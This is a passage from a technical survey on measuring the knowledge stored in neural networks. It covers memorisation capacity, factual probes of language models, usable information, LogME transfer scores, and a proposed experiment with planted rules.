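If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a sentence and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the trained model needs 230 bits, it has memorised none.

Morris and colleagues measured capacity with data that had no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. As the dataset grew, the amount of information the model memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25.1 million bits, or about 35,700 sequences.

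| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Biographies | Random tokens |
| Information counted | Names and attribute values | Every token |
| Parameters | 1 million to 0.5 billion | 100,000 to 20 million |
| Training | 1,000 exposures per fact | 1 million steps with 2,048 sequences each |
| Bits per parameter | 2 to 2.3 | 3.51 on average (3.83 with 32-bit parameters) |

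The two figures are consistent. Morris and colleagues define capacity as the most that a model can memorise from any kind of data, so a lower figure for biographies is expected. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and how to find the right value from a name, neither of which is counted.

Varied wording is probably not the main cause of the gap. Allen-Zhu and Li also used random ID numbers in one fixed sentence pattern, and the best models again stored just over 2 bits per parameter. The amount of training may matter more. A model trained for a million steps would process each of 35,700 random sequences about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biographical fact. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the figure of 2 from the loss and tested quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits) separately, although Morris and colleagues write that the figure came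 from quantisation, which would be another difference between the studies.

A model filled with random tokens would have zero information transfer, as with random labels. On text from FineWeb, a collection of web pages, models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. With more data, they memorised less and predicted new text better. The figure of 3.6 is therefore a storage limit, and a model close to it may have learned very little in the second sense of knowledge.

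### Question lists for released models

Neither calculation works for a released model, because outsiders don't know which facts its training text contained or how often each appeared. They can ask the model questions instead. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions at seven levels of rarity, such as when a university was founded or what field a little-known computer scientist researches. It leaves out questions that a model could answer by calculation or a general rule.

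Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of the number of parameters explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Part of this close fit may come from how Li chose the questions. Li dropped any question that a more capable test model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which favours questions that larger models answer better. Refusals also affect the count, since a model that often refuses can lose tens of percentage points on questions it could have answered correctly.

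The results from questions and from synthetic biographies agree on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such a model stored 1.3 times less per parameter of synthetic biographies than an ordinary one, although it used 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Li found that the total number of parameters predicts accuracy on questions better than the number in use.

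### Facts that a model ranks correctly but does not produce

A model can store a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) collect many possible answers to a question and score each one. They define knowledge as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while the internal score comes from a linear probe on its features.

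Google's Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Of the six answers shown, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are correct and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Ranking the answers by the model's probabilities put the correct answer first in only three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

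Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question, used another language model to judge them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The internal score was higher than every external score for all three models and all four types of question. On average, it was 40% higher than the best external score, though the difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

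Random ranking gets half of the pairs right on average, so the score has no natural zero and can't be converted into bits. A gap of 40% therefore doesn't mean that the models store 40% more facts than they express. In practice, choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

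*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) questions whether such knowledge is hidden. In its controlled test, the difference between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid answers well. A probe improved the ranking score by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion. The models often ranked answers correctly but set the threshold for "yes" wrongly. In ordinary question answering, ten surface features of the answers predicted correctness on new data at least as well as the probes. A probe's success may therefore partly reflect the form of an answer.

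*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) used 13 models' answers to questions about facts from Wikipedia to test whether models store more facts than they produce. It concluded that the strongest had encoded over 95% of the facts. Models failed to recall facts more often when the facts were rare or when the question reversed the usual direction, such as asking who was responsible for an achievement instead of what a person achieved.

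### How the test changes the count

A small change in how a model runs can change which facts it recalls. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded the values entering each layer to 4 bits. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries.

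With the best 4-bit setting, each model got 139 to 164 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got 44 to 58 right that it had previously missed. The answers lost under different settings overlapped 1.1 to 2.6 times as much as they would if the losses were independent, so some facts are more easily lost than others.

The models lost rare facts most often. They lost 43% to 51% of the answers that none of the other three models had got right, and 6% to 9% of those that all three had got right, except for Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 19% of the latter. The average loss on running text shows little of this damage. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on the questions fell by 10% to 23%.

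In their main tests of quantisation, Sathyanarayanan and Xu left the weights at full precision and rounded only the values passing through the network. They conclude that quantisation removes knowledge, but the facts may still be in the weights, and some might reappear if the questions were phrased differently.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a much more lenient test. They count a fact as accessible if the model gives the correct answer after any rephrasing of the question, change of instruction or change in how its output words are selected, provided the change adds no hint. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

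Of the questions that the models first got wrong, 62% got a correct answer under at least one variation, 36% got only wrong answers, and 2% got no correct answer but at least one expression of uncertainty. When one of the instructions allowed the model to say "I don't know", the share with only wrong answers fell to 4% and the share with expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The classification became fairly stable after about ten rephrasings. Further rephrasings can only move facts into the accessible group, so the share that never had a correct answer is an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge.

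Accepting a single success also makes lucky guesses more likely to count as knowledge. Kim and colleagues checked that the rephrasings did not make the correct answer more likely on average, which helps to rule out hints in the wording but does not rule out guesses. *Adaptive-Depth Is a Finishing Stage* (2026) applies a stricter rule to its own synthetic biographies, counting a fact only if the model completes it exactly in at least four of five fixed sentence patterns.

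Suppose a model has a 15% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, regardless of the wording. It has an 80% chance of passing a test that requires at least one correct answer in ten attempts, but only a 0.2% chance of passing one that requires at least four in five. Researchers who count stored facts therefore need to report the passing rule as well as the questions.

The loss-based measure for biographies gives partial credit, so it needs no pass mark. If a model assigns a probability of 0.1 to the correct employer and 0.3 to a wrong one, it gets credit for 4.7 of the 8.0 bits needed to pick one employer out of 263. If the model always chose its most likely answer, it would score zero for this fact on an exact-answer test.

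### Facts and skills

Lists of facts work well for questions with short answers that people can check, but much less well for knowledge that a network applies to an unfamiliar input. Translation requires knowing some facts that researchers could count, such as the meaning of a rare word, but also choosing wording that fits the sentence. Li's questions deliberately exclude answers that a model can work out, so the number of facts counted should not rise just because a model gets better at reasoning.

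A network that judges depth or outlines objects usually can't recall a stored answer, because the photograph is new. It could store many bits by memorising the distance of every pixel in 10,000 training photographs and still be unable to tell whether a chair in another photograph is in front of the wall.

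## What a measure for all these tasks must do

Each requirement below addresses one kind of failure in the methods described so far. The list is an original synthesis, not a published standard.

### Seven requirements

- A defined zero. The metric should be zero for a stated reference, such as the untrained network. A raw count means little without one, because a network with random weights can already have knowledge points on about half of its input units.
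- Invariance to rescaling. The result should stay the same if one layer's weights shrink by a factor of 4 and the next layer's grow by 4, or if a house price is in thousands of euros instead of euros. Binned estimates of mutual information can fail the first test, and interaction counts with a fixed threshold fail the second.
- Separation of general regularities from memorised examples. A network that has memorised 1,000 random labels can have a regret of 3,322 bits and still be useless on new images. Both kinds of content may count as knowledge, but they need separate numbers.
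- No double counting of dependent outputs. In the segmentation example with blocks of identical labels, adding up the pixels turned a saving of 2,048 bits into one of 131,072.
- Credit for alternative correct answers. A translator that prefers "He phoned yesterday" should not lose credit because the test set contains "He called yesterday".
- Attribution to single outputs. The metric should show which box, region or word the knowledge concerns. Otherwise, a detector's total could hide the fact that it knows cars well and bicycles hardly at all.
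- Agreement with an outside check. A number can meet the other six requirements and still measure something else, so it should follow a quantity that researchers have established independently.

Some of these requirements conflict. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same label, which is equally likely to be "car" or "road", and a network predicts it perfectly. Without double counting, the network saves 1 bit on the pair. The whole bit belongs to whichever pixel Alice sends first. Averaging over both orders gives each pixel half a bit, but this is a convention, so researchers have to state how they divide the total among dependent outputs.

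### Usable information

Two existing approaches cover several kinds of task. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes the first, which measures how much an observer with limited computation can learn about a target from an input. For example, an encrypted message has high mutual information with the plans it describes, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader without the key.

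Xu and colleagues describe the observer by a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of models that the observer may use. Each model $f$ gives a probability distribution for the target $y$, either from an input $x$, written $f[x]$, or without any input, written $f[\varnothing]$. The usable information is the difference between the shortest average code lengths that the family can achieve without and with the input:

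$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\right] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Here $\inf$ stands for the lowest value that any model in the family can reach or approach. The family must allow the observer to ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. It is zero if the input and the target are independent. If the family contains every possible model, usable information equals mutual information.

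To apply this to a trained network, researchers can use a layer's features as the input and, for example, all linear models as the family. This avoids a problem with mutual information, which can be the same before and after training. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that features can contain a lot of information about a target in a form too non-linear for a given family to use much of it. Training can make that information usable. The same paper describes a conditional version, which counts only the usable information that another variable doesn't already provide. If that variable is an untrained network's features, the untrained network would score zero.

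For numeric targets, the result depends on what the family assumes about errors. Suppose every model predicts a normal distribution with the same fixed variance $\sigma^2$ and can choose only its mean. The code length of a target, in nats, is then

$$-\ln f[x](y) = \frac{(y - \hat{y}(x))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the predicted mean. Without an input, the best prediction is the average target, and the expected squared error is the variance of $y$. With the input, it is the mean squared error of the best model. The second term is the same in both cases and cancels out, which leaves

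$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \frac{\text{var}(y) - \text{MSE}}{2\sigma^2}$$

Xu and colleagues set $\sigma^2$ to 1/2, so the usable information is exactly the reduction in squared error. For linear models this equals $R^2$ times the variance.

In the earlier example of a network that estimates distances, the variance was 100 square metres and the MSE was 6.25 square metres. With $\sigma^2$ fixed at 1/2 in whichever unit is used, the usable information is 93.75 nats in metres and 937,500 nats in centimetres. If the family also allows the variance to be fitted, the result is 2 bits in either unit, as before. A fixed variance makes sense if it represents a stated tolerance and is converted when the unit changes.

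Xu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the estimation error, which is rarely possible for mutual information, but the bound can be loose. For linear models with small weights, and inputs and targets of length at most 1, the bound is 0.32 nats from 10,000 examples, with 90% confidence. The quantity being estimated cannot exceed 0.5 nats in this case if the target is a single number. Reducing the bound to 0.03 nats would take a million examples.

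A pointwise version applies to single outputs. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative, which means the model would have predicted that output better without the input. For example, if a source sentence lowers the probability of the correct word from 0.25 to 0.125, that word scores −1 bit.

The cross-mutual information of translation models has the same form, with a language model as the observer that sees no input. Usable information therefore covers several of the savings in code length from earlier sections, but it has the same problems with dependent pixels and alternative translations.

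### LogME

The second approach is the transfer score, which estimates how well a pretrained network will perform on a new task after fine-tuning (further training on that task). Engineers use these scores to choose among many networks without fine-tuning them all. They are relevant here because researchers can check them against the networks' actual performance after fine-tuning.

You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, proposed a score that works for both classes and numbers. They pass $n$ labelled examples through the unchanged network and collect the features in a matrix $F$. They then ask how probable the targets $y$ are under a linear model of these features. Instead of using the single best set of weights $w$, they average over all sets:

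$$p(y|F,\alpha,\beta) = \int p(w|\alpha)\,p(y|F,w,\beta)\,dw, \qquad \text{LogME} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\alpha,\beta}\ln p(y|F,\alpha,\beta)$$

The weights have a normal distribution around zero with variance $1/\alpha$, and the errors have variance $1/\beta$. Averaging over the weights protects against overfitting. With 1,000 feature values and 100 examples, some set of weights almost always fits the targets perfectly, but the average is high only if a good share of plausible weights fit them well. If the target consists of several numbers, You and colleagues average the score over them. They treat a class as a list of zeros with a single 1.

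The score was evaluated by weighted Kendall correlation. Kendall's coefficient is an average over all pairs of networks, counting +1 if the score and the fine-tuned performance put the pair in the same order and −1 if they do not. The weighted version gives the best networks more influence. On nine image classification datasets with ten networks, the lowest correlation was about 0.5, and most were 0.7 or 0.8. On dSprites, a set of simple drawings whose size, orientation and position the network has to predict, it was 0.84. Scoring one network on photographs of aircraft took 50 seconds, compared with about 45 hours for fine-tuning with a search for the best settings.

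LogME is useful for ranking networks, but its value has no meaningful zero. A short calculation shows how far off it can be. If the features are useless, the best linear model has all its weights at zero, and for $K$ equally common classes the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln K - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln K - 1.42$$

With 100 classes, the usual number for the aircraft photographs, useless features would score 0.88. Kaichao You and colleagues report scores between 0.934 and 0.950 for four networks on this dataset, so nearly all of each score would remain if the features were useless. The score for useless features also rises with the number of classes, from −0.27 for ten to 0.88 for 100, although more classes usually make a task harder.

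This probably explains why LogME mostly ranked tasks backwards in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues, 2022). The paper used LogME to predict which of many tasks a single network would do best on, and made the tasks by choosing between 2% and 100% of the classes in a dataset. LogME's average correlation was −0.781, while a trivial score based only on the number of classes reached 0.866. When every task had half of the classes, LogME's correlation rose to 0.462. Subtracting the starting value from each score might fix much of the problem, and it would also give LogME a defined zero.

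The subtraction would also solve the problem of units, because multiplying a numeric target by $c$ lowers the score by $\ln c$ whether or not the features are useful. Rescaling all of a layer's weights by one factor doesn't change the score, because $\alpha$ adjusts to it. Rescaling each neuron by a separate factor would change both the score and the entropies used to identify knowledge points, even if the next layer cancelled out the rescaling.

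### Transfer scores for boxes

Fouquet, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2023), in *Transferability Metrics for Object Detection*, extended LogME to detectors. They crop the feature map to each object's true box, so that every object has its own features. Their score, TLogME, is the sum of one LogME for the class and one for the four numbers that describe the box. Two other transfer scores, H-score and TransRate, are always zero for a dataset with a single class.

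TLogME correlated moderately with average precision after fine-tuning. On five very different datasets, its correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.10 for class-only LogME. Part of this gap comes from chess pieces, whose classes were new to the detector but whose positions were easy to predict because the pieces stand on a regular board. On 20 sets of everyday objects, TLogME's correlation was 0.56 for a detector based on a vision transformer. For one based on a ResNet, it fell from 0.60 after 5 epochs of fine-tuning to 0.28 after 30, which was no longer statistically significant. Longer fine-tuning lets a network learn more of what it did not know at the start, so a score for its initial knowledge should predict its final performance less well.

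Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Transferability Assessment for Selection of Pre-trained Detectors*, ran a larger test with 33 detectors and six datasets, in which plain LogME had an average weighted Kendall correlation of only 0.19. They attribute this to several problems: features at a single resolution suit large and small objects badly, coordinates vary too widely for a simple linear model, and squared error treats the four coordinates separately and penalises large boxes more. The class part of the score may also fail if there is only one class.

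Det-LogME, Wang and colleagues' version of LogME, scores classes and boxes together and adds the IoU between the true boxes and those that the linear model predicts. Its average correlation was 0.57, but it reached only 0.34 on crowds of people and 0.42 on medical scans of small lesions. On the lesions, the IoU part alone had a correlation of −0.05. They explain that IoU is zero for every box that misses the object, however near it is.

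Det-LogME ranks detectors better than LogME does, but it is a worse measure of knowledge. Wang and colleagues rescale its two parts to run from 0 to 1 across the 33 detectors before summing them, so the sum is no longer in bits, and adding a detector to the pool can change the scores of the others. Both detection scores also start from the true boxes, so they don't measure how well a detector finds objects. The classification tests on cropped photographs also left this out.

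### Transfer scores for pixels

A segmentation network has far too many outputs for most transfer scores. In *Transferability Estimation for Semantic Segmentation Task*, Tan, Li and Huang (2021) therefore averaged their score over several random samples of pixels. Agostinelli and colleagues sampled 1,000 pixels per image, favouring rare classes. They ran about 297,000 segmentation experiments with networks trained on 17 datasets, varying the set of networks, the target dataset and the measure of success. LogME was the best of five scores in 56% of the experiments. Changing only the target dataset often changed the ranking of the scores. The average agreement between such rankings was 0.23, where 1 means identical.

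Which score performs best depends heavily on the set-up. *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability* (2021) also used 17 segmentation datasets, but concluded that its own score, which measures how much the classes overlap in the features, was the best overall.

LogME has done worse on medical scans. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation*, fine-tuned 23 networks on nine segmentation, two classification and three regression tasks. On the four segmentation tasks that they used to compare scores, LogME had an average Kendall correlation of −0.107. On the classification and regression tasks, it was between 0.055 and 0.105, depending on the layers used. LogME's success on dSprites therefore doesn't carry over to predicting numbers such as a patient's age or survival time.

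One likely cause is double counting. *Topology-Driven Transferability Estimation for 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models* (2026) criticises earlier scores for treating voxels (the 3D equivalent of pixels) as independent samples. If every voxel appeared 64 times, LogME would count the copies as new evidence, which would weaken its protection against overfitting. The paper instead proposes linking similar features into a tree and comparing the tree with the arrangement of the labels.

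Tang and colleagues' method, InsightRank, had average correlations of 0.431 for segmentation and 0.352 for the other tasks. It compares two networks at a time and chooses the statistic according to their designs. For two transformers in a segmentation task, it ranks the one with smaller activations higher. This rule may predict performance among these 23 networks, but it doesn't meet the requirement that a measure be invariant to rescaling. The comparison also favors InsightRank on classification and regression, because Tang and colleagues used all five of those tasks to develop it. Its three highest-ranked networks never included the best one on these five tasks.

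The same benchmark shows a limit of fine-tuning as an outside check. A network that started from random weights, and so had no earlier training, came second out of 23 at estimating brain age. Performance after fine-tuning therefore reflects the network's design and the new training data as well as what it learned in earlier training. A check for knowledge should compare each pretrained network with an untrained one of the same design.

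### The metrics against the requirements

The table applies the seven requirements to the main metrics. The entries are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. "Depends" means the answer changes with the probability model or family researchers choose, and a dash means the metric doesn't use the target.

| Metric | Zero | Rescaling | Memorised examples kept apart | No double counting | Alternative answers | Single outputs | Outside check |
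|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge points | no | partly | no | – | – | no | mixed |
| Information transfer | yes | partly | yes | depends | no | partly | yes |
| Mutual information, binned | no | no | no | depends | no | no | mixed |
| Interaction counts | no | partly | no | no | no | yes | partly |
| Stored facts, from the loss | yes | yes | counts only these | yes | yes | yes | yes |
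| Usable information | yes | depends | yes | depends | no | yes | partly |
| LogME | no | partly | partly | no | no | no | mixed |

Information transfer is rated only "partly" for rescaling because measuring it requires training the network further. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the network's first predictions, but it changes the later training steps and therefore the code length. Usable information separates memorised examples from knowledge only if researchers measure it on new examples.

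The count of stored facts does best, mainly because Allen-Zhu and Li wrote the data themselves and so knew how much there was to learn. Nobody knows how much there is to learn from ordinary photographs or translations, but researchers could generate images from rules they chose, and so know how much a network could learn that applies to new images.

### Comparing a detector with a translator

A more basic objection, even to a metric that met every requirement, is that no single number can show whether a detector contains more knowledge than a translation model. A bit that helps place the edge of a box may share only its name with a bit that helps choose a verb.

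The earlier examples support the objection. The detector could save up to about 23 bits per object, or 163 bits for an image with seven objects. The translator saved 60 bits per sentence compared with a language model and 260 compared with equal probabilities for all words. The detector therefore "knows more" than the translator if the translator's reference is the language model, and less if it is equal probabilities. The comparison is also between one image and one sentence, and there is no reason to treat these as equal amounts of work.

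Bits provide a common scale for comparisons that share a task and a reference model. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* presents this common scale as the key strength of usable information. If two detectors save 120 and 150 bits per image on the same test images, compared with the same reference, the second predicts the boxes and classes better by 30 bits per image. A shared unit also lets researchers add up the savings on the parts of one task. But it doesn't make the bits of different tasks equally important, and it doesn't determine which reference to use.

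A report on a network that performs several tasks should therefore list the savings separately, each with its task and reference, instead of giving a total. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a total would hide large differences between tasks. None of their 23 networks was among the best three on every task, and the one that was best at estimating brain age came 14th in predicting survival.

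### A test with planted rules

The experiment proposed below would test whether each metric rises with the number of rules a network has learned, for four forms of output at once. Nobody has yet reported results from it. Zhang and colleagues did something similar for one form of output, using their artificial two-word language, and Allen-Zhu and Li did so for facts.

A program draws scenes with several objects, each partly hidden behind a screen. Every object has one of 256 surface patterns. One network, the backbone, computes features for the scene, and four small output networks, called heads, use them. For each head, the pattern determines one of eight values:

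- Classification: the class of the object nearest the camera.
- Depth: the object's real height, which together with its apparent height gives its distance.
- Detection: how far the object continues behind the screen, since the box has to include the hidden part.
- Segmentation: which of eight outlines the hidden part has, since the label map has to include it.

For $N$ of the 256 patterns, the program draws the value once and uses it in every scene. These are the planted rules, each containing $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. For the other patterns, it draws a new value in every scene, so there is nothing to learn. The images and the range of possible targets stay the same for every $N$, which prevents the kind of error that LogME had with the number of classes. If all patterns are equally common, a network that has learned every rule saves an average of $3N/256$ bits per relevant object, or 0.75 bits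 for 64 rules and 3 bits for 256.

Each task needs its own independent rules. Researchers could then plant 256 rules for depth and none for detection, and check that only the depth score rises. Testing five values of $N$ on four tasks, with five random sets of rules for each combination, would take 100 training runs.

A network may not learn every planted rule, so researchers should test each rule on new scenes and count those that the network applies correctly. They should then compare the metrics with that count, which would serve as the outside check.

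Small changes to the set-up would test the other requirements. Training repeatedly on the same 1,000 scenes would let the network memorise values that follow no rule, and this should not raise a measure of general regularities. Giving depth in centimetres should not change the result either. In the segmentation task, if 400 hidden pixels each belong to half of the eight outlines, a measure that treats pixels as independent would give 400 bits for a rule that contains 3. For some patterns, the program could accept two values as correct and choose between them at random. This would show whether a network that always gives the same one loses credit. A scene with one object that follows a rule and one that doesn't would show whether the measure assigns the knowledge to the right object.

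If a metric rises by the same amount per learned rule in all four tasks, there is good reason to think it measures the same thing in each. If it rises at different rates, it can compare networks only within a task. If it stays flat for depth or detection, it doesn't work for that form of output. Knowledge points may stay nearly flat in all four tasks, because the network has to process every pattern to determine whether a rule applies, so it may use the same parts of the image whether it has learned 16 rules or 256.

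The test design favours metrics based on code length because it defines the amount of knowledge in bits. Its rules are also simple lookups, which are much easier to describe than perspective or the shape of a bicycle, so a metric could pass the test and still fail on photographs. Translation would need a companion test with an invented language, in which $N$ words have fixed translations and the translations of the rest change from sentence to sentence.
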